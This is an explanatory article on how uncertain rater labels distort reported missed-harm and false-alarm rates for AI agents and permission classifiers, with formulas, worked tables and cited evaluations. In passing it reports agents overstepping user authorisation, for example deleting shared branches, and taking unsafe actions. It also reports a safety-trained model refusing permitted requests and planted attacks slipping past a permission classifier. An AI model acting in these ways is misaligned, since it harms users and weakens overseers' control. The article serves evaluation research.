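# How uncertain labels distort reported missed-harm and false-alarm rates for AI agents

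## What the two error rates measure and where their labels come from

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, send messages or move money for a user. Some actions it could take would do harm or go beyond what the user allowed. In those cases it should refuse, stop, ask for confirmation, block the action or report it. Any of these counts as an *intervention*. In many products a separate model, usually called a guardrail or permission classifier, decides whether to intervene. The same error rates apply to that model, so "agent" will refer to both.

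An agent can make two kinds of error. Missed harm is when it carries on but should have intervened, and a false alarm is when it intervenes but nothing was wrong. Developers publish a rate for each. To compute either rate, a person or model, called a *rater*, has to decide whether each test case warranted intervention. The recorded decision is the *label*. Raters make mistakes and disagree with one another, so a published error rate reflects their errors as well as the agent's.

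### Two errors, two denominators

Every test case has a *true status*, which is whether it warranted intervention. Comparing this with what the agent did gives four possible outcomes. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports all four counts for the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In auto mode, a permission system approves or blocks actions in the user's place. The researchers gave the agent 128 deliberately ambiguous housekeeping requests, such as cancelling old jobs or deleting old branches of a code repository, and scored the 253 actions that would have changed something.

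| | Warranted intervention | Did not warrant intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked the action | 27 (harm caught) | 22 (false alarm) |
| Auto mode allowed the action | 115 (missed harm) | 89 (rightly left alone) |
| Total | 142 | 111 |

The *missed-harm rate*, or false-negative rate, is the share of cases warranting intervention in which the agent did not intervene. Here it is 115 out of 142, or 81.0%. The *false-alarm rate*, or false-positive rate, is the share of cases not warranting intervention in which the agent intervened. Here it is 22 out of 111, or 19.8%.

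Each rate is calculated within one column of the table, because an agent can miss a harm only where there is one and raise a false alarm only where there is none. Other denominators give quite different numbers. The 22 false alarms are 8.7% of all 253 actions and 45% of the 49 blocks. It is useful to know how often a block is wrong, but that share depends heavily on *prevalence*, the share of test cases that truly warrant intervention, which is 56% in this table. If auto mode had the same two error rates on 10,000 actions of which only 100 were harmful, it would block about 19 harmful actions and about 1,960 harmless ones, so 99% of its blocks would be wrong.

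That calculation assumes that harmful and harmless actions are as hard to judge in one test set as in another, which is rarely true. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and they warn against comparing their rates with Anthropic's.

Neither rate means much without the other. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails on 80 lawful and 80 forbidden requests. Qwen3Guard, a content filter not designed to check permissions, let through every lawful request and 72 of the forbidden ones, giving it a false-alarm rate of 0% and a missed-harm rate of 90%. Another set-up blocked every forbidden request but let through only 10 of the lawful ones. Its reviewing model often wrote answers that the software could not parse, and the software blocked the action by default when this happened. Of the 80 forbidden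 requests, 58 were blocked for this reason, and the reviewing model actually denied only 22. Anyone who publishes these rates has to decide beforehand whether a block caused by an unreadable answer counts as an intervention.

### The auto mode evaluation of March 2026

Auto mode came out on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design and the developers' own tests. Read-only actions and edits inside the user's project folder go ahead without a check. Everything else goes to a classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations or tool output. A fast first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reasons about whatever the first one flagged.

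Anthropic reported that the classifier had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls (single uses of a tool by the agent) from its employees' sessions. It measured the missed-harm rate on two other sets. The classifier missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went past what the user would have approved. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send sensitive data outside.

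The labels in these three sets have very different origins. The artificial data leaks were generated as leaks, so their labels were known from the start. The 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so each label depends on a person having noticed the problem. A harmful action that an employee approved and nobody looked at again could not enter the set. Such actions may well exist, since Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts and pay less attention when prompted constantly. The 17% figure therefore can't show whether the classifier does better or worse on harms that people overlook. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first pass, which probably makes the result look somewhat better than it would on fresh cases.

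If nearly all of the 10,000 tool calls were harmless, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% amounts to about 40 blocked calls, and someone must have decided that those blocks were mistakes. Anthropic does not explain how it judged them. People may have reviewed each blocked call, or the company may have treated ordinary employee traffic as harmless and counted every block as a false alarm. The second method would count a block as a false alarm even if it prevented real damage.

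Because the two rates come from separate sets, they also don't show how common harmful actions are in daily use, which is needed to work out what share of blocks are justified. The rates describe an early version of the classifier, which Anthropic has since strengthened. After further tests, including a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

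### AURA-Eval: scoring both errors on paired cases

Anthropic could collect thousands of everyday tool calls but had to wait for dangerous ones to occur, whereas benchmark builders can write both kinds. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) started with 157 recorded agent sessions from R-Judge, an earlier collection. They cut each record at a point where the risk had appeared and the agent had to decide what to do, then had the model under test write the next thought and action. They also varied the records, for instance by raising the number of people affected or removing a confirmation step.

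The benchmark differs from others in sorting cases by whether the agent can do what the user wants without causing the harm. In a "no-safe-path" case, no action both fulfils the request and avoids the risk, so the agent should intervene. In a "safe-path" case, at least one action does both, so the agent should proceed. In one pair of cases, the request is to shut down a computer at midnight. In the no-safe-path version, a video editor is still running and the system warns of data loss, while in the safe-path version all work is saved. The benchmark has 624 no-safe-path and 625 safe-path cases, which puts prevalence at 50% by design, and 816 of the cases form 408 matched pairs.

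The table gives the results for the five models that Shang and colleagues class as frontier. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer ones since.

| Model | Unsafe actions, no safe path | Unsafe actions, safe path | Outright refusals, safe path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.8% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 5.4% | 0.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 32.2% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.0% | 6.4% | 0.5% |
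| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.0% | 7.4% | 1.0% |

The first two columns both count unsafe actions, so neither is a false-alarm rate. The figures for no-safe-path cases come close to a missed-harm rate. Those for safe-path cases show how often a model did something harmful when it could have fulfilled the request harmlessly. Needless caution appears only in the last column, and only in part, because that column counts just flat refusals, as a share of the safe-path responses that the judges rated safe. It leaves out cases where a model stopped to ask for an unneeded confirmation, which are also false alarms in the sense used here.

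In the matched pairs alone, the frontier models acted unsafely in 30% to 40% of the cases with no safe path and in 2% to 3% of the matching cases with a safe path. The gap between the two kinds of case is therefore not due to which scenarios ended up in each group.

Scoring both kinds of case matters most for a model like RealSafe-R1 32B, which its developers trained specifically for safety. It acted unsafely in 36.1% of the no-safe-path cases, less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. But 10.7% of its safe responses to safe-path cases were flat refusals, roughly ten times Gemini's share. A benchmark made up only of dangerous cases would have ranked it higher and missed these refusals.

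AURA-Eval uses two kinds of label. Several language models had to agree on whether each case had a safe path. A panel of three models then decided by majority vote whether each response was safe, and human raters checked a sample of those verdicts. A wrong safe-path label puts a case in the wrong column of the two-by-two table, and a wrong response label puts it in the wrong row.

### Why a label can be uncertain

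Some wrong labels are slips or misreadings. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user tells a coding agent to deploy a project by running a particular program. The agent runs it, but the program also overwrites a source file, replacing the code with a comment. A rater who reads only the command will see that the agent did what the user asked and mark the case as harmless. The case does have a right answer, which the rater could find by comparing the files before and after the run.

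In other cases the record lacks the fact needed to decide the label, most often what the user had authorised. Anthropic describes an agent that was asked to "clean up old branches" and started deleting branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A rater cannot tell which from the record, although the user could easily clarify. Anthropic's classifier treats whatever the user has not specified as unauthorised. This convention makes labels consistent without establishing what the user wanted.

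Writing the user's permission into a test case makes its label more certain, but Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Overeager Coding Agents* that it also changes the test. They ran Claude Code on pairs of tasks that were identical except for a passage stating what the user had consented to. The agent overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the passage and 0.0% with it. With the passage, the agent no longer has to work out the limits of its task, which is a large part of what one would want to measure. The cases with the most certain labels may therefore also be the easiest.

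Competent people disagree about some cases even when they have all the facts. In one AURA-Eval scenario, a user wants to send a file of customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers to an outside marketing agency. The user approves sharing "standard marketing contact info" in advance and then becomes unavailable. All nine models compared sent the file, and the judges marked all nine as unsafe. One reasonable rater might agree with the judges because the customers never consented and privacy law may forbid the transfer. Another might hold that the user had the authority to decide and did decide. More time or a fuller record would not necessarily settle their disagreement, which is about how much a user's permission should count. Such a case is safe or unsafe only relative to a standard that someone has to choose.

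A small check by Ji and colleagues shows that these difficulties occur even when the rules look mechanical. Their benchmark lists exactly which targets each request authorises, and a language model applied the list to every action. A human rater, working independently from the same definitions, agreed with the model on 44 of 50 actions. Three of the six disagreements concerned file edits with no clear target, for which the correct answer was ambiguous. In the other three, the target was permitted, but the raters disagreed over whether the agent affected safety by editing a file directly instead of using the proper command.

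### A running example

Nobody knows the true status of every case in a real evaluation, so this example uses invented cases whose status is known. Of 1,000 cases, 100 warrant intervention, so prevalence is 10%. The agent misses 5 of those 100, so its true missed-harm rate is 5%. It also intervenes needlessly in 18 of the other 900, so its true false-alarm rate is 2%.

The evaluator cannot see these figures and has only the agent's decisions and the raters' labels. Each rater misses 10% of the cases that warrant intervention (10 of the 100) and wrongly flags 5% of the rest (45 of the 900). The raters therefore make both kinds of error more often than the agent they are grading. A *reported rate* is an error rate that the evaluator computes as if the labels were correct.

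One more assumption concerns whether different parties make errors on the same cases. *Conditional independence* means that, once the true status of a case is known, one party's error on it doesn't change the probability that another party errs on it too. Under this assumption, two raters who each overlook 10 of the 100 harmful cases will both overlook about one of the same cases, since 10% of 10% is 1%. If the same ten misleading commands fool both raters, they will overlook all ten together. Conditional independence still allows the raters to agree on most of the 1,000 cases because both are usually right. It concerns only how their errors overlap within the 100 harmful cases and, separately, within the other 900.

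The same assumption can hold or fail between a rater and the agent. In the running example, it holds unless stated otherwise. The deployment program that overwrote a source file suggests how it fails in practice. *Shall We Approve?* reports that auto mode allowed that command, and a rater who saw only the command's text would probably have allowed it too.

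## How label errors shift the rates and limit the best possible score

When an evaluator scores an agent against imperfect labels, some of the agent's correct decisions count as errors and some of its errors count as correct. These two kinds of scoring mistake rarely cancel out. If the agent and the rater err independently, wrong labels raise the reported missed-harm and false-alarm rates of any agent that does better than chance. The size of each increase depends largely on how common harmful cases are in the test set, and it can be several times larger than the agent's true error rate.

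### Two formulas for the reported rates

The evaluator computes the reported missed-harm rate over the cases a rater labelled "warranted". Let *P* be the share of these labels that are right. The other 1 − *P* are harmless cases the rater wrongly flagged.

Let *m* be the agent's true missed-harm rate and *f* its true false-alarm rate. On the harmful cases in this group, the agent carries on with probability *m*, and the evaluator rightly counts a missed harm each time. On the harmless cases, the agent carries on with probability 1 − *f*. That is the correct thing to do, but the evaluator counts it as a missed harm too. Weighting each part by its share gives:

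reported missed-harm rate = *mP* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *P*)

The cases labelled "not warranted" work the same way. Let *N* be the share of these labels that are right. On the truly harmless cases, the agent raises false alarms at its true rate *f*. The remaining 1 − *N* are harmful cases that the rater overlooked. The agent correctly intervenes in these with probability 1 − *m*, and the evaluator counts each such intervention as a false alarm:

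reported false-alarm rate = *fN* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *N*)

Both formulas assume conditional independence, meaning that the agent errs as often on mislabelled cases as on correctly labelled ones. If the agent misjudges the same commands as the rater, both reported rates are lower than the formulas predict.

Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, give the same pair of equations, in other symbols, for classifiers that learn from mislabelled data. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, derive the equivalent for medical tests and write it as a bias, meaning the gap between the reported and the true rate. In the notation used here, the two gaps are:

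reported − true missed-harm rate = (1 − *P*)(1 − *m* − *f*)

reported − true false-alarm rate = (1 − *N*)(1 − *m* − *f*)

The factor 1 − *m* − *f* is positive for any agent that intervenes more often on harmful cases than on harmless ones, so label errors make such an agent look worse than it is. The factor grows as the agent improves, so label errors add the most points to the rates of the best agents. For an agent that decides by tossing a coin, *m* + *f* = 1, so label errors don't change its score.

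The missed-harm bias disappears only when *P* is 1, meaning the rater never flags a harmless case. It then doesn't matter how many harmful cases the rater overlooks and so leaves out of the "warranted" group. The cases in the group are all harmful, and under conditional independence the agent misses them at its usual rate.

### The running example with one rater per case

If a single rater labels each of the 1,000 cases in the running example, the labels divide as follows.

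| | Labelled "warranted" | Labelled "not warranted" |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 90 | 10 |
| Truly harmless | 45 | 855 |
| Total | 135 | 865 |

A third of the "warranted" labels are wrong (45 of 135), so *P* is 66.7%. Only 10 of the 865 "not warranted" labels are wrong, so *N* is 98.8%.

The agent misses 5% of harmful cases, so it misses 4.5 of the 90 correctly labelled ones on average. It also correctly continues in 98% of the 45 harmless cases that the rater labelled harmful, which adds 44.1 apparent misses. The reported missed-harm rate is therefore 48.6 out of 135, or 36%, compared with a true rate of 5%.

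Label errors distort the false-alarm rate much less. The agent raises 17.1 false alarms among the 855 harmless cases. It also catches 9.5 of the 10 harmful cases that the rater overlooked, and the evaluator counts these as false alarms too. The reported rate is 26.6 out of 865, or 3.1%, against a true rate of 2%.

Someone who reread all the apparent misses with perfect judgement would find that about nine in ten were the rater's mistakes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a similar check on an automated evaluator that judges whether a model has given in to a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round its safety training. The evaluator and the first human label disagreed on 84 responses. Reviewers relabelled all 84 without seeing either verdict. They reversed the human label on 16 of the 74 responses that the evaluator had apparently missed, and on 2 of the 10 that it had apparently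 flagged by mistake.

About a fifth of the apparent errors were therefore label errors, far fewer than in the running example. But the reviewers reread only the cases where the evaluator and the first label disagreed. They missed any case where both were wrong in the same way, so the review could only lower the evaluator's error count.

*GLiGuard* (2026) examines some of the errors that the GLiGuard safety classifier made on five benchmarks and also finds wrong labels. Some of the prompts that the classifier flagged had been labelled safe even though they asked about lethal methods or covert poisoning. Cases like these are the (1 − *m*)(1 − *N*) part of the false-alarm formula. The paper concludes that the classifier's true false-alarm rate is lower than the benchmarks suggest. That is probably right, although the developers were judging their own system and looked only at cases scored as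 errors.

### Why rare harms suffer most

The rater in the running example flags 90% of harmful cases and 5% of harmless ones, so a harmful case is 18 times as likely as a harmless one to get a "warranted" label. How often that label is right also depends on the ratio of harmless to harmful cases. The odds that it is right are 18 to 1 when the two are equally common, but 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, when there are nine harmless cases for every harmful one.

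The table compares test sets with different prevalence, using the same agent and rater for each. The last two columns give the reported rates for a perfect agent, which never misses a harm or raises a false alarm.

| Prevalence | "Warranted" labels that are right | Reported missed harm | Reported false alarms | Perfect agent: missed harm | Perfect agent: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.4% | 83.7% | 2.1% | 84.6% | 0.1% |
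| 10% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 3.1% | 33.3% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 94.7% | 9.9% | 10.9% | 5.3% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 99.4% | 5.6% | 47.2% | 0.6% | 48.6% |

The agent's true missed-harm rate is 5% and its true false-alarm rate is 2% in every row. A developer who moved from a balanced benchmark to a test set with 10% prevalence would see the reported missed-harm rate rise from 9.9% to 36%, even if the agent and the care taken in labeling stayed the same.

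Label errors most distort the rate for whichever kind of case is rarer, because common cases mislabeled as rare ones outnumber the few rare cases labeled correctly. Harm is rare in most deployments, so label errors mainly distort the missed-harm rate. In a benchmark made up almost entirely of dangerous cases, they mainly distort the false-alarm rate.

*Assessing Diagnostic Tests* (Omurtag and Fenton, 2012) reports this reversed situation in a hospital study that compared two readings of brain-wave recordings from emergency patients, one made with the patient's medical details and one without. Most recordings were abnormal, and the reading without details appeared to have a high false-alarm rate. This was partly because so few recordings were normal, which meant that misreadings made up a large share of those the reference reading had classed as normal.

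When harm is rare, reducing the rater's false flags makes the reported missed-harm rate far more accurate than reducing the rater's misses does. If the rater in the running example stopped missing harmful cases but still flagged 5% of harmless ones, the reported rate would fall only from 36% to 33.9%. If the rater still missed 10% of harmful cases but flagged only 1% of harmless ones, it would fall to 13.5%. Raters who worry about missing something dangerous tend to flag whenever they are unsure, so the missed harms counted from their labels are mostly harmless cases they wrongly flagged.

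In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. They calculate that if 0.1% of views are violations, a labeller that wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will produce about as many false detections as true ones. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling prompts to keep false flags as low as possible while still finding a minimum share of violations. A perfect agent scored against such error-prone labels would appear to miss about half of all violations.

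Dobi and colleagues add that when specialists review the false flags, they typically find borderline material that falls just inside the rules. An agent may well raise false alarms on some of the same material, which would make the inflation smaller than the formula predicts.

Some harms are even rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A rater who caught all of these messages but wrongly flagged one in a thousand ordinary messages would still make about ten false flags for each correct one.

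The asymmetry also affects other statistics based on machine-made labels. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines regressions in which an AI model has labelled who received some treatment. When 3% of people received the treatment, the labeller's misses must outnumber its false positives by roughly 33 to 1 to account for half of the bias.

### The score of a perfect agent

For a perfect agent, *m* and *f* are both zero, and the formulas reduce to 1 − *P* and 1 − *N*. In the running example these are 33.3% and 1.2%. The rater's errors alone produce both figures, and no improvement to the agent can lower both.

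The running agent's reported missed-harm rate of 36% is therefore less than three points above the rate a perfect agent would score. Without that comparison, a reader will conclude from the 36% that the agent is dangerous, when it has little room to improve.

An agent that raises no false alarms cannot have a reported missed-harm rate below 33.3%, but other agents can. An agent that intervened in every case would have a reported rate of zero. This makes fixed targets risky. Suppose a company requires a reported missed-harm rate below 10% before it releases an agent. With these labels, even an agent that never missed a harm would fail unless it also intervened needlessly in more than 70% of harmless cases.

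Medical researchers have long dealt with this problem because a new diagnostic test may be better than the method used to judge it. McHugh, Snyder and Yager (2019), in *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations*, simulated a test on 100 patients who had a disease and 100 who did not. They reversed a random 5% of the reference diagnoses and rescored the same test results.

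| | Correct reference | 5% of reference diagnoses wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missed disease | 3.0% | 7.1% |
| False alarms | 15.0% | 20.6% |

A 5% error in the reference more than doubled the apparent rate of missed disease. The formulas predict 7.1% and 19.1%, so the simulated false-alarm rate is slightly higher than expected, which is unsurprising with only 100 patients in each group. The distortion was relatively mild because half of the patients had the disease.

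McHugh and colleagues also tried an approval rule that required a test to detect 99% of disease. When 5% of the reference diagnoses were wrong, a perfect test failed the rule more than 99.999% of the time. They recommend that researchers report a test's performance relative to a perfect test's score against the same reference. This advice would also suit agent evaluations, which could publish estimates of 1 − *P* and 1 − *N* beside the two reported rates.

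Their paper also includes real data from a trial of a blood test for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Three experts had diagnosed each patient from the case notes. The researchers measured the test's performance by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. The AUC was 0.887 for the 290 patients on whom the three experts and the treating hospital all agreed. It fell to 0.818 when the researchers included all 447 patients and forced a diagnosis for each one. McHugh and colleagues then took the 290 agreed cases and corrupted 7.5% of the diagnoses, their estimate of the error rate in the full group. The AUC fell to 0.815, close to the 0.818 observed in the full group.

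Label error is therefore large enough to explain the whole drop, but some of the drop may be real, because patients who divide experts are probably harder for the blood test too. McHugh and colleagues reply that when they kept only the unanimous diagnoses, the test did about as well in patients with pneumonia, a group that often divided the experts, as it did elsewhere. But that comparison rests on 45 patients, and the unanimous cases are likely to be the easy ones.

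Differences between categories of harm are ambiguous in the same way. If an agent's reported missed-harm rate is higher for privacy violations than for deleted files, the agent may be worse at recognising privacy violations, or raters may find them harder to label.

### What label errors do to rankings

Developers often use these rates to choose between agents, but label errors don't affect every agent's missed-harm rate equally. The term (1 − *f*)(1 − *P*) shrinks as *f* grows, so raising more false alarms lowers an agent's reported missed-harm rate. When the errors are independent, about 5% of these false alarms fall on harmless cases that the rater also flagged, and the evaluator counts each of them as a harm caught. Only 135 cases in the running example are labelled "warranted", so a handful of these miscounts moves the rate by several points.

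The table compares four agents on the running example's 1,000 cases.

| Agent | True missed harm | True false alarms | Reported missed harm | Reported false alarms | Mean of the two reported rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 33.3% | 1.2% | 17.2% |
| Running example | 5% | 2% | 36.0% | 3.1% | 19.5% |
| Ten times the false alarms | 5% | 20% | 30.0% | 20.9% | 25.4% |
| Worse on both counts | 10% | 20% | 33.3% | 20.8% | 27.1% |

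The agent with ten times as many false alarms as the running agent misses the same number of harms, but its reported missed-harm rate is six points lower than the running agent's and also lower than the perfect agent's. The last agent misses twice as many harms as the running agent, yet its reported missed-harm rate is lower too. Ranking the four agents by this reported rate would tie the best agent with the worst.

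Publishing both rates helps identify the two trigger-happy agents, whose reported false-alarm rates are about 21%. The third agent catches no more harm than the running agent, but a reader would probably conclude from the two rates that it accepts more false alarms in return for catching more harm.

The mean of the two rates, known as the balanced error, ranks all four agents correctly. Adding the two formulas shows that the sum of the reported rates equals (*m* + *f*)(*P* + *N* − 1) plus a constant that is the same for every agent, so a lower true sum always produces a lower reported sum as long as *P* + *N* is greater than 1. Blanchard and colleagues cite a proof that no other measure built from the two rates has this property for every level of label noise and every prevalence.

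The balanced error preserves only the ranking of the agents. The agent in the running example has a true balanced error of 3.5% but a reported one of 19.5%. Differences between agents also shrink, in this example to about two thirds of their true size, which makes them harder to detect in a small test set. The measure gives one percentage point of missed harm the same weight as one point of false alarms, which few developers would accept if the harm were a wiped database. The ranking also relies on conditional independence, so an agent that tends to make the same mistakes as the rater can still gain an unfair advantage.

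Overall accuracy, the share of all cases in which the agent's decision matches the label, is less reliable. In the running example, each harm the agent misses adds 0.8 disagreements with the labels on average, and each false alarm adds 0.9. If the rater made both kinds of error equally often, these two numbers would be equal and the most accurate agent would always rank first on measured accuracy. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that only uniform, symmetric noise of this kind guarantees the correct top rank. In one of its experiments, 42% of the labels were wrong in a lopsided way, and the decision tree that looked best was 18% less accurate than the best one available.

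Because 0.8 and 0.9 are so close together, label errors would rarely change how accuracy ranks agents in the running example. A more serious problem is that, even with correct labels, accuracy would rank an agent that never intervened above one with 5% missed harm and 20% false alarms. In 1,000 cases, the first would make 100 errors and the second 185.

### Why agreement between raters is not the ceiling

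An AI agent can score higher than the rate at which human raters agree with each other. A perfect agent disagrees with a rater only when the rater is wrong, whereas two raters can disagree because either of them is wrong. If two experts give the same verdict on 77% of cases, an agent could therefore score above 77%, although researchers often treat that figure as the limit.

Suppose two raters are each right with probability *a*, their errors are independent, and there are only two possible verdicts. They agree when both are right, which has probability *a*², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *a*)². If they agree on 77% of cases, then *a* = 0.867, so a perfect agent would match either rater on about 87% of cases.

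Under the same assumptions, an agent exactly as accurate as the raters would match one of them 77% of the time. The agreement figure is therefore the score at which an agent is as accurate as the people grading it. An agent that was truly right in 95% of cases would score 83%.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) derives a similar limit from weaker assumptions. It allows raters' errors to overlap and assumes only that a rater is no less likely to be right when another rater is right. The rate at which two raters agree is then at least the product of their accuracies. If they are equally accurate, each one's accuracy is at most the square root of their agreement rate, so raters who agree 77% of the time can be right at most 88% of the time. This is slightly above the 87% limit because it ignores cases where both raters are wrong.

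They also show that an agent's rate of agreement with human labels is a lower bound on its true accuracy, provided that where the label is wrong, the agent is more likely to be right than to repeat the mistake. Together, the two bounds can certify that a model is more accurate than the average rater. Several models passed this test when they applied it to published results on judging the sentiment of a text and on whether one sentence follows from another. The condition is least likely to hold for models trained on human labels, because they may have learned the same mistakes.

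Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed by simulation, in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, that a model can agree with raters better than the raters agree with each other. Two artificial raters labelled items at random, with probabilities that depended on a single feature of each item. A simple statistical model learned from 1,000 items, half labelled by each rater. On 100 new items, the average F1 score was 0.67 between the model and the raters, and 0.58 between the two raters. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with the share of positives found. The model did better because it always gave the more likely label, whereas each rater sometimes gave the less likely one by chance.

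Richie and colleagues then varied how noisy the raters were, how much their standards differed, whether the model's verdicts were noisy, and whether it lacked information that the raters used. The model scored higher than the agreement between raters in 46 of 54 combinations. In all eight exceptions, it lacked some of the raters' information. Richie and colleagues also cite 20 real systems that had already exceeded the supposed ceiling. Many researchers probably believe in the ceiling because, for a long time, most systems performed too badly to reach it.

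In a safety evaluation, label errors can greatly inflate the reported missed-harm rate even when the ceiling on overall agreement is high. Two raters like the one in the running example would agree on 89.7% of cases, and a perfect agent would match either of them on 94.5%. But 45 of the perfect agent's 55 mismatches fall among the 135 cases labelled "warranted", so its reported missed-harm rate would be 33%.

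### The clinicians who rated ChatGPT

The 77% figure comes from an evaluation OpenAI reported in October 2025, when it described changes to how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses to serious mental health situations and judged whether each one was desirable. Two clinicians gave the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time, depending on the topic or set of responses.

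If the clinicians were equally accurate and erred independently, each was right about 82% to 87% of the time. A perfect automated grader would then appear wrong on 13% to 18% of responses when scored against a single clinician. If clinicians also err equally often on good and bad responses, a single clinician would mark 13% to 18% of a flawless model's responses as undesirable.

That would also affect OpenAI's main comparison, in which clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. If mistaken verdicts add a similar amount to both models' totals, the true reduction is larger than the reported one. OpenAI's automated evaluations scored the new model at 91% to 97%, above the range for a single clinician. These scores can be higher because they depend on the automated grader's errors, which OpenAI did not report in the announcement.

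The range of 82% to 87% probably overstates how often the clinicians are right. For two equally accurate raters, a given agreement rate implies the highest accuracy when their errors are independent, unless they tend to avoid making the same mistakes. With 77% agreement and independent errors, both would be wrong on about 2% of responses. If both were instead wrong on 10%, perhaps because they had the same training or because the conversation left out something important, agreement would still be 77%, but each would be right only 78.5% of the time.

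Raters can also agree by chance. Two raters who each marked a random 87% of responses as desirable would agree 77% of the time. OpenAI calls the clinicians' reliability "fair", which suggests they did better than this, but does not say how their verdicts split.

For this reason many studies report a chance-corrected figure, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes a safety test for mental health chatbots, reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 between clinicians who had practised with a detailed rubric. This is a much stronger result than OpenAI's 77%. If the clinicians used two verdicts equally often, 0.77 would correspond to raw agreement of 88.5% and, under the same assumptions as before, to individual accuracy of about 94%.

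The calculation also assumes that each response has a correct label, which clinicians either give or miss. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. Three psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes and then rated 360 chatbot responses on eight five-point scales. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the responses. They disagreed more on responses about hallucinations, suicide and self-harm than on those about ADHD, so a single ceiling on scores for all topics would be too high for some of the most dangerous ones.

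Much of the disagreement had a consistent direction. On the scale for how well a response respected the limits of an AI's role, one psychiatrist gave 2 out of 5 to 92% of responses. Of the 170 responses that a colleague rated 4, this psychiatrist rated 163 a 2. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if it didn't claim to be providing therapy and suggested professional help. A chatbot could therefore satisfy the colleague every time and still get low marks from the stricter psychiatrist, and estimating either one's error rate wouldn't show which of them to follow.

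## Collecting labels whose errors can be estimated

An evaluator who knows how often raters overlook harms and how often they flag harmless cases can invert the bias formulas to recover the agent's true rates. The evaluator can't estimate either rater error rate from one label per case, however carefully the rater works. Estimating them has to be planned for when deciding which cases to label, who labels them, how many raters read each case, what the raters see and which labels get a second reading.

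### Which cases to label

The most certain labels come from harms that the evaluator plants, because no rater has to judge them. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Claude Code's auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Auto mode's classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as a rate for everyday use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points. Nobody knows how closely planted harms resemble what the agent will meet in use.

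A random sample of real actions is representative, but it contains few harms. If 1% of actions are harmful, a sample of 1,000 has about ten, so each one the agent misses adds about ten percentage points to its missed-harm rate. It is more efficient to label every action that a simple filter flags as suspicious and, say, one in fifty of the rest. When the rates are calculated, each flagged action must then count once and each of the others fifty times, because it represents fifty actions.

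Leaving out these weights can make conditions look different when they aren't. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), a model scored images produced under eight experimental conditions, and four people checked 168 of them. The researchers picked seven images for each combination of condition and score, even though some scores were much more common under some conditions than others. Without weights, their estimate of the model's bias was off by more than 0.38 points in one condition. With weights, they found no significant difference in bias between conditions, but with only 21 images per condition, they could not have detected a difference smaller than about 0.45.

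Weighting can't correct for cases that had no chance of being selected. Anthropic compared manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026, using only real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. A model graded them and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they leave out any harm the pipeline missed. Auto mode would also look safer than it is if the pipeline flagged harmless auto mode sessions more readily than harmless manually approved ones.

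### Harms that somebody noticed

Many collections of real failures contain only cases that a user or employee happened to notice. A study that Anthropic published in August 2026 lets us work out how this affects the rates. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission prompt. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Auto mode then judged the same commands.

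Anthropic gives the totals and the number of commands that only one side blocked. The other counts follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

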